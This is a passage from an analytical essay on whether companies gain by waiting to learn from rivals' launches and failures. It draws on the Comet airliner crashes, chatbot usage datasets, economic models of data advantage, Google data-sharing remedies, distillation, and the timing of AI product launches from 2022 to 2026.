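Even the finding about an organisation's own failures is uncertain. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested a common method in this field, which predicts an organisation's next result from its running totals of past successes and failures. When they applied it to random data in which nobody learned anything, it wrongly showed a significant effect close to half the time, compared with about 5 percent for a sound test.

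The problem comes partly from how the running totals work. Of the launches an organisation makes after its second failure, up to and including its third, every one except the last is by definition a success. Because failure always comes after successes have built up, the method treats those successes as a cause of failure. To match the overall failure rate, it then has to treat past failures as a cause of success.

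Bennett and Snyder list the rocket study among those that use this kind of method, but they don't claim to have refuted it, because other features of a study's analysis may reduce the problem. They also ran a more direct test on 111,719 American liver transplants, checking whether results at a hospital improved after a patient died within a day of surgery. The next patient's risk of dying that quickly was about 70 percent higher, though with a wide margin of error, possibly because whatever had gone wrong continued.

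An organisation can overlook a serious problem when nothing terrible happens, as NASA did with the space shuttle. In 2002 the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely, and NASA investigated only briefly. The next year, the same kind of foam loss led to the destruction of *Columbia* and the deaths of its seven crew. NASA's investigators then went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes.

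### The Comet and its American rivals

The British company de Havilland, which built the first jet airliner, is a favourite example of a pioneer whose rivals profited from its mistakes. Its Comet entered passenger service in May 1952. The Comet flew much higher than propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold more pressure.

On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets while engineers looked for the cause. They didn't find it, but they thought fire was the most likely explanation. They made dozens of modifications, and the Comet went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's permission to carry passengers.

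Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split open after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including the aircraft's real ones. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the metal is stressed. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost near Naples about 900. Wreckage that the Royal Navy recovered near Elba showed the same kind of failure.

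De Havilland had tested a section of cabin for fatigue before the crashes, pressurising it about 18,000 times without a failure. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to about twice its normal pressure to check its strength, and this had made the metal around the openings more resistant to fatigue than it was in the aircraft that carried passengers.

A public court of inquiry into the de Havilland Comet crashes heard the evidence in late 1954 and published its report in February 1955. Any manufacturer could read how the cabin had failed and why de Havilland's tests had missed the danger.

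| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1952 | Boeing's board approves a jet airliner prototype |
| May 1952 | The Comet carries its first fare-paying passengers |
| January and April 1954 | Comets break up near Elba and Naples |
| June 1954 | The test cabin fails in the water tank |
| July 1954 | Boeing's prototype flies |
| February 1955 | The court of inquiry publishes its report |
| June 1955 | Douglas announces the DC-8 |
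| October 1958 | The improved Comet 4 and the Boeing 707 begin transatlantic service |
| September 1959 | The DC-8 enters service |

These dates rule out part of the usual story. Boeing committed before the Comet had carried a paying passenger, so it wasn't waiting to see whether people would fly in jets. Its prototype flew before the inquiry opened. Boeing took the swept wings and the engines hung below them from its own B-47 bomber, whereas the Comet's engines sat inside its wings.

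The Comet's passenger windows had rounded corners, although the best-known version of the legend says that it crashed because they were square and that Boeing learned from this to make them round. The break near Elba started at an opening in the roof for a radio aerial, though the cabin tested in the tank did fail at the corner of an opening in its side. The inquiry found that stress near the corners of openings in general could be much higher than de Havilland had calculated. Douglas could read the report while it was designing the DC-8, which it gave larger windows than the 707's.

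The Comet's influence on regulation and testing is easier to document. In 1956, American rules began to let manufacturers show that an airliner could survive the failure of one part of its structure, making it "fail-safe", instead of proving that the part wouldn't fail from fatigue. Boeing reinforced the 707's cabin to stop cracks from spreading. It also made a film in which blades pierced a pressurised fuselage without making it burst, to address the fear the Comet had created among airlines and passengers.

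It is harder to say what Boeing and Douglas would have done if the Comets hadn't crashed. American engineers already knew about metal fatigue, which had broken the wing of a Martin airliner in 1948. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers admitting that, without the Comet crashes, the same disaster would have happened to one of them. He may well have been right, but he was not a neutral witness, and a remark made in sympathy is weaker evidence than design records would be.

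The Comet's crashes probably didn't decide the commercial race by themselves. The original Comet carried about 40 passengers and couldn't cross the Atlantic without stopping. The Comet 4 entered transatlantic service about three weeks before the 707, but the 707 carried far more people. Airlines bought more than 500 each of the 707 and the DC-8, while de Havilland built little more than 100 Comets of all types.

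Douglas is the closest example of a company that chose to wait. It was still selling propeller airliners and was in no hurry to replace them. It had the full inquiry report from the start of the DC-8 programme, but the 707 entered service almost a year before the DC-8 and outsold it. Boeing took more of the risk but could still use the findings, because the report came nearly three years before the first production 707 flew.

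### When a rival's failure is useful

For a rival's failure to be relevant to a follower, their technologies have to be similar in the part that failed. The Comet looked very different from the 707, but both had thin aluminium cabins that expanded and contracted on every flight. Two drugs can have the same target but different side effects. Krieger cites a study of 142 projects at the drug company AstraZeneca in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's intended target, and the other half from side effects elsewhere in the body. A rival with the same target would need to worry about the first kind, but might learn nothing from the second. A follower often can't tell how correlated its risk is with the rival's until someone explains the failure.

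Rivals also have to see a failure to learn from it. An airliner crash makes the news, but a stent that works slightly worse than another may never attract attention. And companies can abandon a project without announcing it. Krieger found many drug projects that were still officially in phase II although no one had reported any progress for years.

Knowing why something failed is much more useful than knowing only that it failed. After the Comet crash near Elba in January 1954, de Havilland fixed the wrong things, even though it had every reason to fix the plane, full access to the design and the help of its main customer. A competitor reading about the crash at the time could have concluded only that jets were dangerous, or that the Comet was. Drug companies face a similar problem, because a rival may announce a failure in a few lines and publish the details years later or never.

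Finally, the follower needs time to use what it has learned. A company can stop a drug trial quickly, and in Krieger's data the strongest reaction came within six months. Changing a product takes longer. A follower that has already built its factory or sold its first units may learn from a rival's failure only that it has a problem too. Software is usually easier to change than an airframe, so an AI company may need less time if it knows how to correct the fault.

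A rival's failure is useful only if the technology is similar, the failure is visible, its cause is known and there is enough time to learn from it. Such failures can be uncommon even if each condition is fairly likely to hold. If each held independently in 70 percent of cases, only 24 percent of failures would meet all four. These numbers are invented, but a company that plans to wait and learn should consider how likely its own rival's failures are to meet all four conditions.

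In several of these cases, others learned little from a rival's launch or failure until a public body intervened. A government laboratory found the fault in the Comet, and a public inquiry explained it. American regulators required the stent trials that European doctors learned from. Disclosure rules let drug companies follow each other's trials, and the British government eventually published the oil companies' well results. In an industry without such institutions, a company that waits for a rival to launch may see complaints and headlines but never find out what went wrong.

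The failures that rivals learn from often harm people who had no say in the matter. Patients in a clinical trial agree to take part, and an independent board can stop the trial if the drug proves dangerous. The 56 people who died near Elba and Naples were flying on a government-certified aircraft and had not agreed to test it. The second crash, near Naples, killed 21 of them because nobody yet understood what had caused the first.

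## What rivals can learn from a deployed AI system

Unlike the stents in Grennan and Town's study, a chatbot leaves a record of its everyday use, because every conversation passes through the operator's servers. That record belongs to the operator, so a rival that waited has to learn by trying the product, reading conversations that some users agreed to make public, and following what the operator, researchers and the press report.

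### What outsiders can see

A rival's staff can open accounts and start testing an AI system on the day it launches. They can check its price and speed, try it in dozens of languages, and find out which requests it refuses. A company deciding what its own chatbot should refuse could ask the new one a thousand borderline questions and study the answers. It can run as many tests as the operator's usage limits allow, but its testers will ask only the questions they think of. They can see how the chatbot answers a question about divorce, but not how many people ask one.

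A follower could use public collections of chatbot conversations to decide which tasks to design for. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. The collection holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *WildVis* (2024) presents a tool for exploring such collections and reports a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A chatbot company might take that as a reason to add image generation to its own product.

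People who come to a research site for free access are not a cross-section of customers, though, and some of the traffic isn't conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, but excluded everything from September 2024 onwards because of huge spikes in daily activity. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted chatbot uses by language, first from screenshots on Twitter and then from WildChat. The two sources showed different patterns of use, which the paper attributes to how each was collected.

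The other well-known collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), has a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a demonstration of an open model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) traces them to up to 210,000 internet addresses. Many of the users were there to test the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. A company that took them as typical would overestimate how often its customers will try to break its chatbot. The conversations are more useful for deciding what a content filter must withstand in its first week.

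Operators sometimes publish studies of their own users, with far better samples. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, classified a representative sample of conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the sample contained 1.5 million conversations, at a time when the product had 700 million weekly users. Writing was the most common use at work, and programming was a fairly small share of the total. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Silicon Canals. A rival could use these figures to decide how much to invest in everyday advice rather than office tools. But the study covered only the consumer product and left out companies that buy access for their staff, so the figures probably understate use for work.

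Anthropic publishes a similar series, the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of job they relate to. The first report, in February 2025, drew on roughly a million conversations, more than a third of which concerned computing and mathematical work. A firm building a coding assistant could use the index to choose which programming tasks to support first. Neither company's figures represent AI users in general, since Claude evidently attracts more programmers than ChatGPT does.

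Reports of failures come from journalists, researchers and annoyed customers. If lawyers complain that a chatbot invents court cases, a rival can test its own product on case law before launching. But nobody outside the company knows how many conversations went well, so ten screenshots of absurd answers could come from a thousand conversations or a billion. People are also more likely to post a funny or shocking failure than a dull one. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) avoids these problems by looking for failures in a random sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations, whether or not anyone complained. Because it first removed conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, its results are more informative about ordinary mistakes than about misuse.

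Much of this evidence arrives too late for a company that plans to wait only a few months. ChatGPT launched in November 2022. LMSYS-Chat-1M came out in September 2023, the WildChat paper in May 2024 and OpenAI's study in September 2025. A rival that launched six months after ChatGPT would have had none of these, and little evidence beyond its own tests and news reports.

### What the operator keeps

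The operator has the full logs and rarely lets outsiders see them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* began with records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which can't be released publicly, then used WildChat so that others could check its results. Even OpenAI's study reported only totals by category, not the conversations.

Operators also know their retention, the share of users who come back, which distinguishes a product people need from one they tried because it was in the news. Outsiders can't reconstruct retention from public data. After cleaning, the WildChat-4.8M data in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* contained 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 scrambled internet addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address. Someone whose address appears only once may have given up on chatbots or come back from a different network. The paper therefore warns readers to treat its results about individual WildChat users with caution.

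Rivals can't easily tell when a user has abandoned a task. If a public transcript stops after three questions, the user may have got what he wanted or lost patience. The company running the system can check whether he asked the same thing again an hour later. In a coding tool, it may also be able to see whether he deleted the generated code.

An operator can also run experiments on its users, for instance by giving half of them a version that asks a clarifying question before it answers. The operator then learns whether the question made people stay longer or leave. Rivals see only the version it finally releases, not the ideas that failed, so they may spend months building one of those.

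### When user data protects a leader

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, two economists, have worked out how much protection such a record gives. In Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, two firms compete on price over many periods, and each improves its product by serving customers. A customer's value from a firm's product is

*s* + *f*(*N*)

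where *s* is what the product is worth before any learning, *N* is the number of periods in which the firm has served the market, and *f* is the value that learning adds. *f* rises with *N* up to a limit, after which more data makes no difference.

Suppose a leader's AI assistant is worth 14 to a customer each quarter. Learning accounts for 4 of that, and the leader has nothing left to learn. A newcomer's assistant is worth only 10 at first, but the newcomer is better at learning from its users, so its assistant will be worth 13 after one quarter of serving them and 16 after two. The leader would rather cut its price to cost than lose its customers. To win them, the newcomer has to charge 4 below cost in the first quarter and 1 below cost in the second. From then on it can charge 2 above cost.

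Whether entering is worthwhile depends on the newcomer's patience. If it gives each quarter's profit 90 percent of the weight of the quarter before, entering is worth 11.3 per customer. If the weight is 50 percent, entering loses 3.5, so it stays out. If its assistant could never be worth more than the leader's 14, it would never earn back its early losses, however patient it was. The leader's data makes entry expensive, but it can't keep out a well-funded rival that will eventually learn more. This result is more hopeful for followers than that of *Competing Bandits*, in which a small lead in data can grow until one firm has most of the market.

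Data protects the leader less if most of its value comes early. Hagiu and Wright say in *Is knowledge power?* that smart thermostats quickly learn when people like the heating on, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make them, soon had serious competitors. Data also protects the leader less if rivals can buy similar data, as makers of spam filters can, or if it goes out of date faster than the firm collects more. This last condition may matter a lot for AI. Records of how people used a chatbot that could write a paragraph are a poor guide to what they will want from an agent that works alone for a day.

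Rivals can copy some of the improvements a leader makes using its private logs. If a leader learns from its logs that users want to edit a document next to the chat, and adds an editing window, every rival can see the window and build one without the logs. Rivals can't do this when the improvement is in how the model behaves, because a good answer may be the result of thousands of small corrections they can't see.

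Hagiu and Wright think data keeps its value longest where rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system might reach 90 percent accuracy with a moderate amount of driving but need far more to reach 99.99 percent, and that last improvement decides whether it is safe enough to use. By the same reasoning, an AI operator's logs would be most valuable for finding faults that appear once in a million conversations, which a rival's staff would almost never encounter in their own tests.

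A leader's protection also depends on whose experience the data improves. With across-user learning, one customer's data makes the product better for everyone, as when drivers' phones improve the traffic forecasts in Google Maps. With within-user learning, the data helps only the customer who supplied it. An accountant will find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned her filing system, but that gives a second accountant no reason to choose it. Hagiu and Wright find that a leader is best protected when it has both kinds of learning.

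Large amounts of existing data may not help with a new kind of product. The start-up x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's AI company) made an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, argued in 2015 that Google's huge store of emails and calendars gave it no useful data, because none of those emails showed how people reply to a machine that is negotiating a time. The need for such data is the strongest argument for launching an agent early. Public chatbot conversations are a poor substitute for records of people working with agents, such as the records Suleyman wanted for Microsoft's coding tools.

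### How much Google's data would help Bing

Search engines are the best place to measure what user data is worth, because they have used records of searches and clicks for decades. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied why Google has about 90 percent of the market while Microsoft's Bing has so little. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users and recorded their searches with a browser extension.

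The researchers asked one group of users to choose their default search engine, and only 1.2 percent of the Google users switched to Bing. They offered other users money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks and then let them choose freely. Of the Google users offered $10, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept Bing after the paid period ended. Two thirds of the people who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

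For some of the users who tried Bing, the extension secretly reversed the order of the search results. People noticed the drop in quality. Bing's share in this group was 3.4 percentage points lower, which could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate the value of data. They took 43,991 search terms that did not appear in the logs for the previous year and followed each for another year. As searches for a term accumulated, Bing changed its ranking of the results, and people became more likely to click on the top one. According to the paper's formula, the first hundred searches raise that click rate by about 3 percentage points, and almost ten thousand more are needed to raise it by another 4.

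The researchers estimate that with Google's data, Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, but Google's market share would stay at 88.9 percent. Users who had never tried Bing wouldn't know that it had improved, and those who had tried it would hardly respond to such a small change. By contrast, if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent.

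Allcott and colleagues call the estimate about data more speculative than their other results. It comes only from new search terms, so they had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also left out how Google might respond. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and another had consulted for Google in litigation, and the two companies had opposite interests in the answer.

The experiment suggests that a follower that waits may mainly lose the chance to have people try its product first. Google benefits mostly because its users have never given Bing a fair trial. An AI company that launches second can likewise have an excellent product that few people open. If so, *S*, the lasting loss from waiting, comes more from missing customers than from missing data, and a follower could win back some of those customers by paying people to try its product or by getting it installed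 on their phones.

The low estimate for data may not apply to every AI company, because Bing already had billions of searches. Each new record helps most when a company is starting with no users. Even a large search engine often has too little data on a particular query, since 38.7 percent of Bing searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. People may also care more about quality when they use AI for work, where a programmer, for example, quickly notices if an assistant's code doesn't run.

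### Forcing a leader to share

Two governments have ordered Google to give rivals some of its search data. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He issued his remedy decision in September 2025, after hearings at which executives from OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity appeared (Fortune, 2025). *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Google has to share its web index and data from its users' searches with "qualified competitors".

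AI companies can seek that status but don't get it automatically. India Weekly's *Google Appeals Monopoly Ruling Seeks Delay on Data Sharing* names OpenAI among the competitors that could receive data. Google has appealed and asked to delay the sharing. MLex (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May 2026 because sharing was still months away, but required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access so that Google can ask again. That autumn, Google was still objecting that the government's plans went further than the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026.

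The European Union's rule comes from its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Google had offered rivals a dataset of searches since March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed nearly all the rare searches, where a small rival most needs help. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered a different arrangement, set out in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

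| | Google's own offer | The July 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days, otherwise as fresh as Google's own where feasible |
| Rare searches | Removes 90 to 100% of unique searches | Removes searches that are very long or contain rare words such as full names |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |
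| Price | Based on what the data is worth | Based on what sharing costs Google |

To qualify, a company must have at least 50,000 average monthly users of its search service in the EU and pass an independent audit. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. An older AI company that added web search to its chatbot last year would not yet qualify.

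An AI company that qualifies can use the data to improve how its chatbot finds web pages, but the order forbids using it to train general-purpose models. Sharing should start in January 2027, if the courts allow it. Google challenged the order in September 2026 and asked for a suspension, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). In AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the rule would expose private searches "without adequate anonymization". The Commission answers that Google must remove names and account details, place every user in a group of at least 1,000 similar users, and share only with companies whose safeguards an auditor has checked.

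If Allcott and colleagues are right, neither order will help Bing much. A small search engine or a new chatbot may gain more, since it starts with less data. Hagiu and Wright point out that if a firm expects to have to share its data, it has less reason to offer customers low prices to collect it, so customers can end up worse off.

Both orders apply only to Google's search business, so neither gives rivals access to the logs of ChatGPT or Claude. If governments ever extended the sharing requirement to chatbot conversations, they would weaken one reason to launch early.

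### Copying a model's answers

A rival can also use a launched product to improve its own model through distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can write the prompts itself or have another model write them, so it doesn't need to know what real users ask.

A company can use WildChat to observe users by reading their questions, or to distill ChatGPT by training a model on its answers. Researchers distill ChatGPT openly, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* recommends WildChat for teaching models to follow instructions. Vicuna, whose demonstration supplied some of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

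A follower can observe a rival's AI system to decide what to build, and distil the model to build it more cheaply. Distillation can give the follower some of the model's skill at mathematics or programming, but it doesn't show which answers kept customers coming back. It also gives the leader a reason to delay release, because rivals can't copy the answers of a model that nobody outside the company can use. After release, the leader can limit the number of questions per account and close accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk, though rivals can spread their requests over many accounts.

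In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competing model. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese models, since developers seldom publish their training data and models trained on the same public text can resemble each other without it.

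## What happened in AI launches from 2022 to 2026

Meta released a chatbot called Blenderbot to the public three months before ChatGPT, but it made little impression. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to Kowatek's *Google and Meta moved cautiously on AI. Then came OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. For example, Blenderbot would change the subject when a user asked about religion. People could also have found it boring because the model was less capable, an explanation less flattering to Meta.

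OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from ChatGPT either. Willison (2025) recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced it as "an early demo", and that its president, Greg Brockman, later said none of the staff had been very taken with it. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues report in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users in two months. In Golder and Tellis's terms, OpenAI was the early leader in chatbots and Meta was closer to being the pioneer.

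Anthropic and Google also had chatbots by then but had not released them to the general public. Neither has said it held back to learn from OpenAI, but both could learn from ChatGPT once it was out.

### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

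Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since explained the decision more fully. He told Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He didn't describe a plan to watch a rival's users, and Anthropic used the delay for its own research.

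ChatGPT's launch removed that reason for waiting. Amodei recalled concluding that the race had started, so "now we can release our model". Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT.

By then, Anthropic could see that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and it could see what they disliked about existing ones. Roth reports in *Google-backed Anthropic launches Claude, an AI chatbot that’s easier to talk to* that Anthropic described Claude as less likely to produce harmful answers than some competitors, such as Microsoft's Bing. Anthropic was evidently using its rivals' faults in its marketing. This doesn't show that those faults led Anthropic to change Claude, since its safety research had begun before ChatGPT came out.

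#### What the delay cost

Amodei told the podcast that the delay was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo estimates that it likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But both judgements depend on the assumption that Claude could have been roughly as successful as ChatGPT, and Anthropic was then a start-up of about 50 people.

Anthropic also had little interest in products at first. Co-founder Ben Mann said in an interview transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025) that he had built the product team from scratch and had to convince the whole company that it needed a product. He didn't say when this happened. If it was after the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a model ready that year but not much of a business to sell it. An early Claude might have become as popular as ChatGPT or been forgotten like Blenderbot, so Anthropic gave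 up only a chance of leading.

The delay also brought Anthropic some benefit. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety took it as evidence that the company would put safety ahead of money. Mann, however, argued that a company can influence policy and pay for safety research only if people are using its products. In his view, a safety-minded company that waits too long loses some of its ability to make AI safer.

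#### Later learning between the two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI learned from each other more clearly in later years. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Its early success with reasoning models showed that the approach was worth the money. Around the end of that year, after seeing this success, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, three people told Reuters, whose report appeared in Inside Retail.

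A year later, OpenAI was the follower. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex, and into selling to businesses. The report doesn't describe the follower in either case as holding back a finished product. Each company was already working in the field and changed its priorities when the other succeeded. A company can do that without having delayed a launch.

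Competition has also become a reason for Anthropic to launch. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said in September 2026 that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had recently called on the whole industry to release new capabilities more slowly. In 2022, Anthropic could hope that its restraint would keep a race from starting, but by 2026 holding back alone would mainly have left more of the market to OpenAI.

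### Whether rumours of Claude hastened ChatGPT

Amodei believes that because Anthropic waited, "probably the world gained a few months". But Anthropic's work on Claude may also have brought ChatGPT's launch forward.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which carries the same Reuters report, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI heard in November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing one. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. The fuller text in Inside Retail adds that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

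If that account is right, the rumour undid much of the delay that Anthropic's restraint would have achieved. Assuming Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude at the end of August 2022, its restraint delayed the public race by three months. If OpenAI had heard nothing and had launched in mid-March 2023, the delay would have been about six and a half months, so the rumour would have cancelled more than half of it.

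This calculation assumes OpenAI would have kept to a date it once considered, but the company might have changed the date for other reasons. One group at OpenAI was already building a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface, so the company could move quickly once it decided to. Another company might also have launched first.

OpenAI chose to launch, whatever it had heard. But the episode shows why holding back a product quietly may not slow a rival. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals can't tell whether a silent competitor is pausing or racing. The people who spoke to Reuters describe OpenAI learning that Anthropic had a chatbot project, but not that Anthropic meant to hold the chatbot back.

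CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how AI companies and governments can make their intentions believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leaves the sender worse off if it backs down. A private decision not to release a model isn't a costly signal, because the company can reverse it without breaking a promise. To send one, Anthropic would have had to commit publicly to holding its model back, which would also have revealed how good the model was.

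Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. If Altman hurried because he thought a rival was about to launch, the situation was closer to the fear-of-missing-out case in Choi and colleagues' model, where trust would let both firms wait. But OpenAI might have launched early even if it had trusted Anthropic completely, because it had to consider Google and Meta too.

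### Google's slow start and recovery

Google invented the transformer, the design behind all of these models, in 2017. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. In 2022 it let some people try LaMDA in a restricted demonstration but didn't offer it as a general chatbot.

Google's leaders have given overlapping explanations for not releasing a chatbot sooner. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said at a Salesforce conference in October 2025 that Google's chatbot still had too many problems at the time for people to accept it from Google, and that the company might have launched one a few months later anyway. Sergey Brin, one of its founders, was harsher at Stanford University that December. He said Google had invested too little in the technology and had been afraid to release a chatbot because chatbots say foolish things.

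Both men describe a company worried about its reputation. A start-up can call its chatbot a research demo and apologise for its mistakes, but people rely on Google for correct answers, so the same mistakes could do it more harm. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot might replace those results. Kahn (2024), in *Alphabet’s Gemini AI rollout reveals the battle lines of the coming chatbot wars*, calls this Google's biggest weakness. Neither executive's explanation, as given here, is based on this threat to advertising, but an executive has good reason to prefer an explanation about quality to one about protecting profits.

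Google learned from ChatGPT that huge numbers of people would use a chatbot despite its errors. Quartz recounts that Google declared a "code red" and rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* dates Bard's launch to March 2023 and concludes that ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to deploy. In Google's case, the timing and the code red support that conclusion.

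The extra months didn't give Google a better product. Google built the first Bard on a version of LaMDA, and in February 2023 an advertisement for Bard included a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value the day news of the error broke. Google had learned about demand from ChatGPT's launch, but it still had to make its own model accurate.

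Google then merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and tied the new group more closely to its product teams. In February 2024 it replaced Bard with a chatbot that used its new Gemini models, and added the models to Gmail and Google Docs. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, Gemini 3 was earning excellent reviews, and Altman was warning OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes". Anthropic also took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, according to Reuters.

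### Personal agents in autumn 2026

A closer contest followed in autumn 2026, over personal agents that act for their users. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can also start tasks without being asked.

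Meta's agent, Muse, came out at nearly the same time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth, but the figure is Meta's own and measures sign-ups rather than continued use.

Neither agent is a good example of waiting to learn. Both launched around September, so each company must have done most of its development before it could study the other's finished product. Any similarities could come from the same research or from the obvious uses of an agent, such as handling email. Neither report documents either company copying a feature from the other.

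OpenAI had time between September and December to learn from both its first Dots users and the public response to Muse. Its own records of Dots users were probably more useful than the response to Muse. The later release to cheaper plans may reflect this learning, or OpenAI may have needed time to add enough computing power to serve more people.

Anthropic had considered a product of this kind earlier. Mann said in July 2025 that it had built a prototype consumer agent that could operate a computer, but couldn't work out how to make it safe enough for people to trust. It offered the capability only to software developers instead. As in 2022, Anthropic chose not to sell a working system to the public, but this time the reason Mann gave was the product's safety rather than the fear of a race.

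The difficulty of switching may make launching early matter more for agents than it did for chatbots, but three months of use is too short to tell whether the early users of Dots and Muse will stay.

### Who leads among consumers and businesses

Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use, has tracked seven AI assistants on phones since May 2023. Cohen and colleagues analysed its data up to December 2025, when the three leading apps compared as follows.

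| December 2025, mobile apps only | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 392 million | Over 60 million | About 2.5 million |
| Share of daily users | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Revenue per daily user, per year | About $9 | About $0.60 | About $28 |
| Monthly users who open the app on a given day | 43.5% | 17% | 19.5% |

ChatGPT's share had fallen from 89 percent at the start of the study, while its number of daily users had more than tripled. The company that popularised chatbots still had nearly four fifths of this market three years later. Quartz reports that the lead in model quality changed many times over the same period. OpenAI has kept its customers better than its technical lead, as one would expect if people mostly stay with the first assistant they learn to use.

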